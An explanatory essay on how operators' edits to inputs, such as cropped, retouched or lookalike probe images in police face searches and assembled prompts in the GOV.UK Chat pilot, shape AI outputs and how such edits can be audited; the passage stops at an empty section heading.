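# How operators' changes to inputs shape the results of AI systems, and how those changes can be audited

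## What can happen to an input before the model receives it

Preprocessing is any selection, editing, trimming or rewriting of an input before an AI model receives it. A police analyst who crops a frame of security video for a face recognition search is preprocessing, and so is software that adds instructions and background documents to a chatbot user's question. The operator is the person or organisation that prepares an input and submits it to an AI system. One kind of operator is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI model in its own product or decisions. The output seldom shows what preprocessing was done. Some practitioners consider preprocessing a skill that improves results, while critics say it can manufacture a result. Those who defend leaving it unexamined often argue that people check the output anyway.

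### A face search and a chatbot question

On 2 October 2018, cameras in a Detroit shop recorded a man pocketing five watches. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, and his lawsuit produced an unusually full account of a face search. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) traces the picture from the shop to the arrest. King was a paid expert for Williams, but he took the sequence of events from police documents and sworn testimony. Numbers in parentheses mark each point where a person or a program changed the input.

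An analyst at the shop's security firm gave police five videos and three stills from one of the videos (1, person). Detroit police passed the stills to the Michigan State Police, where an image examiner picked one (2, person) and cropped it from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 297 by 365, which cut out the other people in the shop (3, person). The cropped still was the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that an operator submits to a face recognition search. The examiner testified that she altered nothing else. The search software then had to isolate the face (4, program), which measured about 43 by 44 pixels by King's estimate, and enlarge it to the size its neural network accepts (5, program).

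The software compared this face with a gallery, a database of known faces with about 49 million Michigan photographs. Two matching engines, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, each returned 243 faces. An FBI system searched with the same picture returned no faces. Williams's expired driving licence photo was ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photo was also in the gallery but did not appear on that list, and the NEC list had no licence photo of him. The examiner, who had rated the probe image's quality "poor", chose Williams, and a supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. The state police then sent Detroit an investigative lead, a result that police may follow up but may not treat as proof of identity. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020, and four days later the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video.

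The chatbot question is "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is a British taxpayer's reference number. The question is the example in *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025 for a pilot of the government's own chatbot. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds engineering details.

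Before anyone asks a question, a filter reduces a site of more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, mainly by dropping types of document likely to contain personal data (1, program), and another program splits those pages along their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks (2, program). When a user's seven-word question arrives, software checks it for telephone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and would reject it if it found any. A language model classifies the question and picks a way of responding. A search then selects the chunks closest to the question in meaning (3, program) and reorders them by weights that staff have set for different kinds of document (4, program, with people's weights). The software adds a description of the page and headings to each chunk (5, program) and includes instructions that staff have written (6, person). The answering model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the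 pilot, then drafts an answer, and a further model pass screens the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user sees the answer and links to the pages behind it.

Under "data processing methods", the DSIT record has the entry "No additional pre-processing". That is fair if it means nothing beyond the six steps listed elsewhere in the document, but a reader who looked only at this entry would miss them.

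### How a face search produces a list

The software first detects the region of the picture that holds a face. It then aligns the face, rotating and scaling it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. If detection fails, some systems let the operator draw a box around the face or mark the eyes by hand. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a vector (a list of numbers), also called an embedding or template. The system has computed the gallery's vectors in advance, so a search only needs to compute one new vector and compare it with each of them, which is quick.

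Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce vectors that are close together. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) describes line-up tests that rely on this property. Researchers placed a second photograph of a person among photographs of five look-alikes and counted a success when its vector was the nearest to that of the first photograph.

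A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but those in this invented example have three. They all have length 1, so the division doesn't change the result.

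| Gallery face | Vector | Score against original probe (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Score against edited probe (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| B | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The edit kept the ratio of the first two numbers and added a third. If the system's threshold is 0.85, so that it returns only faces scoring at least that high, it returns only A for the original probe and only B for the edited one.

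Vendors use different formulas to calculate similarity scores, and a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance that the two faces belong to one person. King stresses that no score counts as a match across all systems. The operator sees a candidate list, the ranked set of gallery faces that a search returns. Its length depends on the threshold and the number of top matches the system is set to return, according to NPL (2025), a test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A false match is a gallery face of a different person that the system scores as similar enough to return.

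Changing a setting can have the same effect as changing the picture. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, gives an example modelled on Clearview AI's product. With the threshold at 45, the search returns nothing. When the operator lowers it to 42, two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. List length also matters, because somebody has to read the list, and Michigan's had 243 faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. The longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct hits.

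### How a language model call is put together

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and continues it. The deployer's software builds a new sequence for every question. The sequence usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions and is usually hidden from the user. In GOV.UK Chat, these instructions include one to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. In many designs, retrieved text comes next, then any earlier turns of the conversation, then the user's new message.

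Prompt rewriting means replacing or expanding a user's request, by hand or with another model, before the answering model receives it. There is often a good reason for it. A follow-up such as "and for my son?" makes a poor search query, so a chatbot may first have a model turn it into a complete question, and that model has to guess what "and" refers to. Finally, a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, joins the pieces of the input and separates the deployer's instructions from the user's message. Using the wrong template for a model can worsen its answers even when the text is identical.

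All of this has to fit within a limit, either the model's own or a lower one that the deployer sets to save time and money. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens. The system prompt takes 1,000, the software reserves 1,000 for the answer, ten retrieved passages take 700 each and the user's question takes 200. The total is 9,200, which is 1,200 over the limit. Truncation is cutting a text to a fixed length before submitting it, and a programmer must decide what to cut. The rule could be to drop the two lowest-ranked passages, or to shorten every passage, which may remove an exception stated in a passage's last sentence. If the two passages are dropped, the model receives 6,800 tokens, of which the user wrote about 3%.

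### Seven kinds of intervention

The steps in both pipelines, and other steps that operators take, fall into seven types based on what they do to the information in the original input.

| Intervention | What it can remove | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of a frame, passage or gallery | Everything left out, including material that points to a different answer | Nothing to the item chosen |
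| Cropping | Surroundings, build, clothing, other people | Nothing |
| Correction of brightness, contrast, rotation or spelling | Faint detail, or a real mark that looks like a flaw | Small artefacts, such as bright edges after sharpening |
| Invention of detail | Original pixels beneath the new ones | Features from other faces or from a model's training images |
| Truncation | Whatever lies beyond the cut | Nothing, though the remainder may look complete |
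| Rewriting | Qualifications, ambiguity, tone | Assumptions, context, a narrower question |
| Repeated attempts | Failed results, if the operator reports only the last one | Further chances of a match |

In practice, it is hard to separate correcting an image from inventing parts of it. Enhancement, meaning any change that makes an image clearer or easier to search, covers both. It ranges from adjusting brightness to generative restoration, in which a model fills in plausible detail learned from other images. Cruder methods, such as the New York police practice of pasting someone else's eyes into a probe image, also invent detail. The automatic enlargement in the Williams search, which nobody at the state police chose, falls somewhere between correction and invention. It used interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from the neighbouring ones, and as King points out, the added pixels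 do not exactly represent those spots on the person's face.

A facial recognition algorithm cannot distinguish what was in the original photograph from what was added with software or from another photograph, so a match may reflect the edits more than the face. Clare Garvie makes this point in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2023 article in the magazine of NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers.

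The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, limits what these edits can achieve. If Y is the person's identity, x is the picture and g is any operation that uses only the picture, then g(x) cannot carry more information about Y than x does. A restoration model trained on a million faces can fill in details typical of faces in general, but it has no further evidence about this one, so the sharp nostril it draws is a guess. Editing can still help, because a matching engine works well on some kinds of picture and badly on others. Turning a tilted face upright, for example, can let the engine use information that was already in the picture. The limit also does not apply when an operator adds outside knowledge, such as when a clerk adds the right tax year to a vague question.

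### Why the model's error rate does not carry over

If f is the AI system, x is the raw material and g is the operator's change to it, the output is f(g(x)). Published tests measure f by running it on inputs with known correct answers and counting the mistakes. The result holds for inputs like those in the test set, and g can make an input very different from them.

Suppose g replaces every probe image with the same photograph of an actor. The error rate of f is unchanged, but f(g(x)) is worthless. If g instead rotates sideways faces upright, f(g(x)) may well make fewer errors than f alone on the same images. The error rate of the combination can therefore be higher or lower than the published rate for f.

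The probe image in the Williams search had a much lower resolution than the images in NIST's tests. King cites NIST results as high as 99.99% accuracy for the best algorithms, under ideal conditions, on a gallery of 12 million mugshots. The eyes were on average 113 pixels apart in NIST's mugshot test set and 38 in its webcam set, but only 17 to 20 in the probe image. King knew of no large evaluation at that resolution, and vendors had suggested to him that false matches become much more likely below about 35 pixels. Grother's NIST slides include an example of a false match risk at low resolution, a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a stranger. Grother also states that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the right person is in the gallery, the photograph is not too old, quality problems are limited, and nobody has manipulated the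 image.

The extent of testing outside those conditions is disputed. In *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center, Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues told New Jersey's Supreme Court in 2025 that nobody had yet tested accuracy on the blurry, badly lit or edited pictures that police often use. That claim seems too strong for unedited video, since Grother lists a 2024 NIST evaluation of searches for uncooperative people in video. It is better supported for edited pictures, since the same list has no benchmark for searches with pictures an analyst has altered.

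Such a benchmark would have to fix a g, and g varies with who prepares the input. Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use*, a trade-press account of Garvie's earlier research, reports that analysts differ in which photographs they choose and how they edit them. A chatbot deployer can fix g more easily, because its g is mostly software and behaves in much the same way for every user. The Government Digital Service describes testing GOV.UK Chat both component by component and end to end. The end-to-end test measures f(g(x)) directly, but only for one version of g, so it needs repeating when somebody edits the system prompt or the retrieval weights.

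### Ten tries at one picture

Repeated attempts need separate treatment, because each attempt may be harmless in itself. Suppose the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, and one search has a 5% chance of returning a false match above the threshold. The chance that it returns none is 0.95. If the operator makes ten edited versions and their results are independent, the chance that all ten return none is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false match is

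1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

If an operator stops at the first hit and reports only that search, the risk will appear to be 5%, although the risk of the whole procedure was 40%.

The weak assumption is that the searches are independent. Ten edits of one picture share the same bone structure, shadow and missing forehead, so if one version fails to match a given stranger, the next is more likely to fail too. If the versions were so alike that they always gave the same result, ten searches would carry the same 5% risk as one. If they behaved like three independent searches, the risk would be about 14%. For real edits, the risk should be between 5% and 40%, closer to 5% for small changes in brightness and closer to 40% when each version has a different invented chin. These figures also assume that every version keeps the 5% rate, but that rate is f's, and heavy edits may have a worse one.

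The same kind of calculation applies to a single search. Grother gives the chance that a search returns any false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the chance that one comparison between two different people passes the threshold and N is the number of people in the gallery. With an FMR of one in a million and a casino's gallery of 500 known cheats, the chance is about 1 in 2,000 per search. This chance rises with the size of the gallery, although some algorithms keep it roughly constant. An operator who edits the input and searches again repeats all N comparisons.

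This arithmetic does not apply to a system that returns a list of fixed length, because such a system always returns someone. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case at 100% whenever the person sought is not in the gallery. Michigan's engines worked this way. According to testimony that King cites, each returned either 243 faces or none, so two engines gave the examiner 486 pictures from one probe image. Once the software accepts a picture, it is certain to return a name, and further edits cannot raise that chance. They change which names come up and add to the strangers a tired or hopeful examiner may pick from.

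### What "unaudited" means

An intervention is unaudited when an outsider cannot check it. This can happen in three ways, the first being that there is no record. Garvie's article for NACDL reports that few if any American agencies require staff to keep the details of a face search, and that most jurisdictions do not require notes on how an examiner concluded that two faces belong to the same person.

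Outsiders may be unable to obtain a record even when one exists. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, and DSIT describes access only for authorised members of the government's AI team. In criminal cases, the usual way to get such material is discovery, the stage at which one side must hand material to the other. Discovery works badly when the defence does not know that a search took place, and Garvie notes that police paperwork sometimes leaves the search out.

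The record may also lack the detail needed for replay, which means running the recorded input through the recorded system again to see whether the result recurs. A chain of custody, a term from older forensic practice, documents who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Provenance, the wider term for digital material, is verifiable information about where an input came from and how it was changed. Replay requires more than either, because it also needs the system as it was on the day the input was processed. For GOV.UK Chat, that would include the store of chunks, which changes daily.

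The Williams search left far more records than most. King had the video, the stills, the cropped probe image, the emails, the lead report and transcripts of nine depositions, but not the 2019 version of the algorithm. He could not establish whether the software had enhanced the image automatically or found the face without the examiner's help. He estimated what the engine had received by rotating the probe image 13.2 degrees in the Windows Photos app and cropping the face himself.

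## The case that skilled preparation makes results more reliable

Face recognition works best on front-facing, evenly lit pictures of people with neutral expressions, like passport photos. ISO/IEC 19794-5, an international standard for face images, sets out such conditions. Security camera footage rarely meets them, since the cameras often hang near the ceiling and film people who are moving, looking down or half hidden behind someone else. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* reports that recognition models are often significantly less accurate on such pictures. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, automated face recognition largely failed to produce positive identifications, according to *MSU Case Study on Face Recognition*.

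Examiners who edit probe images cite this mismatch as their reason. If an operator submits a poor picture unedited, the search can miss the right person even when the gallery holds a good photograph of him. A system that always returns a full list of candidates will then also show the examiner innocent people. The software also alters pictures that operators leave unedited. When it does so badly, for instance because it has mistaken an eyebrow for an eye, a trained person can correct the error without adding anything to the face.

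ASTM International publishes two voluntary standards relevant to this work. *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (E3445-24, 2024) covers pictures that operators prepare for a search. *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (E2825-21, 2021) covers images meant as evidence in court. *Image Processing Guidelines*, a free document from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), matches E2825-21 almost word for word in many places.

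The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) also publishes free guides, including one from 2020 with nearly the same title as E3445-24 and one from 2022 on preparing images for comparison by eye. It has more than 50 members, made up of law enforcement bodies, intelligence organisations and businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. They include Rank One Computing, whose engine put Robert Williams ninth on its list. The group therefore knows the technology well and has a stake in its use.

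### From cropping to pose correction

*OSAC Facial Identification Subcommittee & FISWG Update* (Sims, 2019), a set of conference slides, gives an early outline of E3445-24. Lora Sims chaired the face subcommittee of OSAC, the forensic standards organisation that NIST runs, at the time. Her outline divides the work into five passes. In each, the operator edits the picture, checks that the software can find the eyes, saves the interim version, runs a search and compares the results with the original, then goes on to the next pass if necessary.

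Before editing, the operator stores the original files and makes lossless copies, which keep every pixel value. JPEG compression usually discards data each time someone saves the file. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the edges of the blocks become visible at high compression. A face of 43 by 44 pixels, the size in the Williams search, spans only about 30 blocks, so a false edge could easily fall across an eye. SWGDE points out that a file's format doesn't show its history, because a .tif file may once have been a JPEG.

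The first pass crops the image to one face so that the software does not search for a bystander. E2825-21 includes a caution for most other operations but none for cropping, although a tight crop can cut off a chin or forehead that the software needs to locate the face. The examiner in the Williams search stopped after this pass.

In the second pass, the operator rotates and resizes the picture, crops it again and deals with the background. Rotation brings the eyes level, as the engine requires. King's reconstruction turned the Williams face by 13.2 degrees. With the eyes 17 to 20 pixels apart, that tilt puts one eye about four to five pixels higher than the other (17 × sin 13.2° ≈ 3.9, and 20 × sin 13.2° ≈ 4.6). But rotation also makes nearly every pixel an estimate from its neighbours. Sims notes that many systems correct small tilts themselves. With those systems, rotating the picture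 by hand may add a round of estimation for no gain.

Resizing should preserve a picture's ratio of width to height, or restore it if it has been distorted. If playback software stretches 4:3 video to fill a 16:9 screen, a face 42 pixels wide becomes 56 pixels wide and no taller. Squeezing the picture back restores the face's true proportions, but an operator who guesses the wrong ratio makes the face thinner or broader than it is. ASTM distinguishes geometric restoration, which reverses a known distortion such as that of a fish-eye lens, from warping, which stretches a picture as if it were on a rubber sheet. The accuracy of restoration depends on how accurately the distortion is described mathematically.

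Sims labels the fourth pass "image processing", which presumably covers brightness, contrast and noise. Digital pictures usually store brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Adding 60 to every pixel lifts a dark eye socket from 20 to 80. It also pushes two patches of forehead at 200 and 240 to the limit of 255, erasing the difference between them. Raising the contrast too far loses detail at both ends of the scale. A nonlinear adjustment can brighten the shadows without changing the highlights, though a severe one can lose detail, reverse colours or create artefacts.

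Smoothing reduces the random speckle that cameras produce in poor light. If software replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block, noise that is independent between pixels falls to a third of its typical size, because averaging nine values divides it by √9. Averaging also blurs any feature narrower than three pixels, which is 7% of the width of a 43-pixel face. Sharpening brings out both small details and noise. ASTM considers a lightly sharpened picture an accurate representation of the scene, but a heavily sharpened one may not be. Removing blur works best when the operator knows the cause, such as defocus or motion, and can design a filter for it.

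Pose correction comes third in Sims's sequence, before these milder adjustments. It turns a face seen from one side towards the camera, so that it resembles the portraits in the gallery. The far cheek is not in the picture, so the operator or the software has to supply it, for instance by mirroring the near side or fitting an average three-dimensional head. Either method can get the cheek wrong, because real faces are not symmetrical and differ from the average. The slides do not define the final step, "subject processing", but it probably means changes to the person shown, such as closing an open mouth or filling in an eye covered by hair.

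The two ASTM standards seem to conflict. Under E2825-21, restoration cannot replace information the camera never captured, and a mirrored cheek does not recover the real one. Defenders of the practice can reply that a search image is not evidence. E3445-24 applies only to preparing a probe image, and ASTM's stricter advice on images for one-to-one comparison still applies. On this view, editing a probe is like trying another spelling of a surname in a search, not like forging a document. The analogy holds only if nobody later treats the edited picture as a picture of the suspect. OSAC's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) sets the same condition for generative restoration and urges "extreme caution".

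Operators cannot judge by eye whether an edit has helped. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison* explains that the patterns an engine uses do not correspond one to one with eyes, noses or mouths. In *Enhancing passport images for face recognition*, one form of noise removal worsened a measure of image quality but did not appear to harm matching when the researchers tested it. ASTM accordingly advises operators to prepare a picture for the search system, not to make it attractive. It also accepts that the effect of an edit varies between systems, that some edits make a search worse and that no edit can help some pictures. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Facial Recognition* promises much more, claiming that new techniques, "part science and part art", can generate leads "regardless of image quality".

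If the effect depends on the engine, a skilled operator needs to know how that engine responds, which takes testing. OSAC's *Post Capture Imaging Processing* (2016) listed scientifically validated ways of improving facial images as a research need, and Sims listed the same need three years later. ASTM E3445-24 (2024) probably drew more on practitioners' experience than on measured gains.

### The safeguards and who enforces them

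The case for editing inputs depends on safeguards as much as on technique. In technical standards, "shall" and "must" normally mark a requirement, while "should" marks advice.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the original image | E2825-21 | Requirement |
| Edit only a working copy | E2825-21 | Advice |
| Record the steps so that a comparably trained person can understand them and extract comparable information | E2825-21 | Requirement |
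| Present the result as a processed image | E2825-21 | Requirement |
| Judge any candidate against the unedited image | E3445-24 | Requirement |
| Keep notes and an audit trail | E3445-24 | Requirement, with the content left largely to the agency |

SWGDE accepts processing in forensic work only if the operator works on a copy and leaves the original unchanged. For face recognition, it also says that trained staff must review the results, agencies must treat them only as investigative leads, and police must do other investigative work before an arrest.

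The rule on records is much firmer for court images than for search images. For court images, E2825-21 says that another trained person should be able to follow the work and get comparable information from the picture. *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, an older guide that SWGDE cites, gives the same reason for keeping records. For search images, E3445-24 requires operators to maintain "agency-specific or mandated notes and audit trails". This rule is useful in an agency with good record-keeping but adds little in one that mandates few notes. Garvie found that few American agencies require staff to keep the details of a face search.

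Even the requirements bind only those who adopt the standard, unless a law, contract or accrediting body imposes it. OSAC keeps a registry of forensic standards it endorses. By late 2026 the registry included guides on capturing facial images and documenting comparisons, but E3445-24 was not among the entries under OSAC's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee*. In 2024 OSAC listed E2825-21 as eligible for the registry but not yet on it.

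Even a place on the registry would not bring inspections. Organisations report their own adoption in a survey, and the form in OSAC (2024) has options from "Full Implementation" to "Will Not Implement". The latest round of reporting opened in July, according to OSAC (2026). The International Association for Identification, the main professional body for forensic identification, offers no certificate in facial identification. An outsider who wants to know whether an agency followed E3445-24 in a particular search is therefore likely to depend on the agency's own account.

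### The parallel case for prompts

Prompt engineers, who write and test instructions for language models, make a similar argument. Untrained users often leave out information the model needs. Someone who types "can I claim it back?" has not named the expense, the country or the tax year, so the model has to guess or answer in general terms. A structured prompt supplies those facts, identifies the documents to rely on and includes instructions for when those documents don't answer the question. The model may respond much better to that version, although only experiments can show how much the wording matters.

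Unlike an image editor, a chatbot can ask the user for missing facts. If the rewriting software guesses the tax year instead, it does much the same thing as an operator who fills in a hidden cheek in a photo. The safeguards are nearly the same too: keeping the user's original question, recording the rewritten one, and checking the answer against what the user asked.

### Finding more people without returning more strangers

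The stated purpose of E3445-24 is to maximise the likelihood that a search "returns a potential candidate". A system with a fixed list length does this for any picture it accepts, so ASTM presumably means a candidate who may really be the person sought. That aim is different from reducing false matches, and an edit that raises the chance of finding the right person can also raise the chance of a false match.

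Another difficulty is that a match from a second pass can be less likely to be right than one from the first. Suppose police run 100 searches on a system with a threshold, and the gallery includes the person sought in 50 of them. The first pass, with a plain crop, returns the right person in 30 searches and a stranger in 5. Examiners reject all 5 strangers, edit the 70 remaining pictures more heavily and search again. The gallery includes the person sought for only 20 of those 70, because the first pass already found the 30 easier ones. If the second pass finds 5 of the 20 and returns strangers at the same 5% rate, it adds 5 right people and 3 or 4 strangers (70 × 0.05 = 3.5).

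In this example, the first pass returned 6 right people for every stranger and the second returned about 1.4, even though the edits did not make a false match more likely. Heavier edits that also raised the false match rate would make the ratio worse. The second pass still meets ASTM's aim, and detectives on a murder case might reasonably want those five extra people. But a candidate from a late pass deserves less trust than one from the first, and investigators can allow for that only if the lead report records which pass produced the name.

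Sims has since recommended, in ASTM (2024), that all processing be minimal. Starting with the lightest edits helps, because an operator who finds the right person early never reaches the heavy ones. But it also means that operators make the heavy edits in the searches least likely to have a right answer. If the person is not in the gallery, each extra pass only adds another chance of a false match.

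Examiners can reasonably reply that a search is only the first of two stages. Medical screening often works this way, with a sensitive test to find as many cases as possible and a more exact one to remove the false alarms. In a face search, the second stage is the comparison with the original image, so the relevant error rate is that of both stages together.

Judging the candidates is hardest when the picture needed the most editing. An operator edits a picture because it is too dark, too small or taken from a bad angle, and someone must then decide from that same picture whether a candidate is the right person. The examiner in the Williams search chose the wrong man even though the picture had not been retouched. Comparing an edited picture with the original can expose features that the edit added, but it cannot supply detail that the camera never recorded. When a picture is as poor as the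 one in the Williams search, it may be best to reject every candidate, even if one of them is the right person.

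## The case that preparation can manufacture a result

An operator who rejects every candidate can either give the detective no name or keep editing the picture until the search returns somebody. Critics object most to edits that add features the camera did not record, because the search is then partly for the operator's guess about the suspect's face. The search returns people who fit the guess, each with a similarity score, and police may take the score as independent support for the guess. In a 2021 affidavit for a criminal case, Garvie wrote that pasting in another person's features gives the algorithm "an intentionally mixed biometric sample".

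### The New York edits

Much of what the public knows about these edits comes from Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, which Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology published in May 2019. The centre had sued the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its face recognition records and obtained thousands of pages, including training slides and sample cases. Garvie also took notes at a 2018 talk by a detective from the NYPD's Facial Identification Section, the unit that runs the searches. Biometric Update reported in *New York seeks return of police facial recognition documents* that New York has asked for documents back more than once, and that Garvie called the NYPD's disclosures inconsistent and selective. The records show what detectives did and taught, but not how often they made these edits.

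The best-known case began on 28 April 2017, when a camera in a New York CVS pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and a search with the still produced no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the unit found clear photographs of Harrelson on Google and searched with those. From the resulting candidate list, detectives picked someone they thought matched the man in the footage. Officers eventually arrested that person for petit larceny, a minor theft charge. Garvie does not report whether he was guilty, so the case shows how the unit searched but does not prove that it identified the wrong person. The unit also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

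Other edits kept some of the suspect's face. Harper's Magazine (2019) listed such edits, including one in which a detective erased exhaled smoke, opened the eyes and added lips and a chin. The detail added by the main techniques came from quite different sources.

| What the detective changed | Where the new detail came from |
|---|---|
| An open mouth | Closed lips from a Google search for "Black Male Model" |
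| Closed or averted eyes | Open eyes from a Google search |
| The hidden half of a face | A mirror image of the visible half |
| A hidden left cheek and chin | Photoshop's clone tool, which copies pixels from one place to another |
| An overexposed or low-quality face | A blur effect that adds pixels |
| A face with too little usable detail | Parts of a photograph of a man who resembled the suspect |
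| A face turned to one side | A 3D model fitted to the visible part and to the measurements of an average face |

Mirroring at least starts from the suspect's own face, whereas the lips came from a model and, judging by the search term, the detective chose them by race and sex. They could make the picture look more like a mugshot, but they contained no information about the suspect's mouth.

The detective who gave the 2018 talk described one edit as a success. A photograph of a suspect with averted eyes had produced no leads, but the same photograph, edited so that the eyes faced forward, produced a possible match. That is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the match could have been either the right man or someone else who looked like the edited picture.

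### How one borrowed mouth changes the ranking

The network computes every number in a face vector from the whole face, so a new mouth can change all of them. Suppose that pasting in another person's mouth moves the probe's vector 30% of the way towards the vector of that person, the donor. This is a simplification, because real networks do not blend faces so neatly. If the original probe is (1, 0, 0) and the donor is (0, 1, 0), the edited probe is (0.7, 0.3, 0), or about (0.92, 0.39, 0) once scaled to length 1.

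| Gallery face | Vector | Score against original probe | Score against edited probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A stranger | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the original search returns nobody, even though the suspect is in the gallery. The edit lowers the suspect's score, but the edited search returns the stranger, who resembles the donor, so the operator has good reason to think that the edit worked.

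The score of 0.87 correctly measures how similar the edited picture is to the stranger's photograph, but the operator would be wrong to read it as a comparison between the stranger and the man in the video. The operator could not detect this mistake from the score, because neither vector records which pixels came from the camera. Garvie's 2019 report gives a hypothetical example in which only 60% of a face comes from the original photograph, yet the engine returns a candidate with a 95% confidence rating.

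The same edit can also help the search. An open mouth may move the probe's vector away from that of the suspect's mugshot, and replacing it with a stranger's closed lips may remove more of that error than it adds. Whether it does depends on the picture, the donor and the engine, and an operator who does not already know who the suspect is cannot tell from one search whether the edit helped.

### Lookalikes and sketches

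In a lookalike search, no pixel comes from the suspect. The detective's judgment of a resemblance is arguably still information, much like a witness's memory, and the search turns it into a list of names. But two people who both resemble the actor may not resemble each other. Suppose the suspect and the actor would score 0.8, and the actor and a candidate also score 0.8. The score between the suspect and the candidate could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 1 (0.8 × 0.8 ± 0.6 × 0.6).

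Choosing from the list brings in the detective's judgement a second time. *A Forensic Without the Science*, Garvie's 2022 follow-up for the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology, warns that the human and algorithmic steps of a search may compound each other's mistakes. In the Harrelson case, a detective thought the thief's blurred face looked like Harrelson's, and the unit then chose from a list of people who looked like Harrelson. The unit could check its choice only against the still, which had already proved too poor to search with. The person chosen can also be far down the list. Garvie cites an NYPD document in which the person police eventually charged had been 319th.

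Researchers have measured how well searches work with sketches, another kind of picture that no camera took. Garvie found at least half a dozen American police forces that allowed such searches, and a brochure from the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, recommended searching even with "forensic busts". She cites a 2013 experiment in which researchers used an engine from Cognitec, a company that advertised sketch searches, to search a gallery of 10,000 faces. The engine returned 200 candidates per search, and these included the right person in 4.1% of searches with forensic sketches and 6.7% of searches with composites. Picking 200 faces at random would include the right person 2% of the time, so the drawings helped only a little.

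NIST obtained better results in 2014 when it searched sketches against a gallery of about 640,000 mugshots. The five most accurate algorithms put the right person in the top 50 in roughly 18% to 27% of searches. But the artist had drawn the sketches while looking at the mugshots, so the test was a best case. The NYPD had also tried sketches, and its detective told the 2018 audience that "sketches do not work". Today's engines may do better than those of 2014, but none can recover the shape of a jaw that the witness has forgotten and the artist had to draw anyway. An examiner can't catch the error by checking the sketch against an earlier picture either, because none exists.

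### A copy of a forged licence

Handling can damage a picture before anyone tries to improve it. In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, were looking for a shoplifter who had left behind a forged Tennessee driving licence. A face search using the licence photo led them to Nijeer Parks, who had nothing to do with the crime but spent ten days in jail.

Accounts differ on how the portrait became the probe image. In the conference slides *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King (2023) states that someone scanned the licence and saved it as a PDF, and that the probe image came from that file. Reisman, a lawyer with the New Jersey branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), writes that an officer photographed the licence with his phone and emailed the picture to Rockland County, New York. An investigator there cropped it and, in words Reisman quotes, "altered the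 photo on the license a little to get the pixels clear". Reisman's account seems better supported, because he worked on the ACLU's brief in Parks's lawsuit and the brief draws on sworn testimony, while King's slide credits its picture of the licence to a blog.

In both accounts, the probe image was a copy of a small portrait printed on a forged card. Printing loses fine detail, a phone camera can add glare and blur, and compression can add false edges. King's slides show that as resolution falls, the similarity scores between two photographs of the same person fall toward the scores between strangers. Once the two ranges overlap, a stranger can easily outrank the right person.

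A low score can be a warning in such a case. King used two photographs of himself to search a research gallery that did not include him. The highest-scoring strangers reached only 0.34 and 0.37, and he treats scores above 0.7 on that engine as a likely match. The candidate photo of Parks scored 594 on a different engine, whose scale runs from 0 to 1,000. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (Wessler, Reisman and colleagues, 2024) cites testimony that this was "not a very high number".

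The police gave the result more authority than the score justified. Half an hour after receiving the lead, a Woodbridge detective replied "that's him". The warrant applications called the result a "high profile comparison", a term the officers had apparently made up, according to Wessler and colleagues. The defendants later told the court that the software gives "a probability of a positive match", but a similarity score is not the probability of a match.

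The Parks case is better evidence of careless handling than of harm caused by editing. To find out whether clearing up the pixels caused the false match, someone would have to search the same gallery with the same engine, using the untouched photograph. The Williams search also went wrong, even though the examiner had only cropped the picture.

### Unmasking with generative tools

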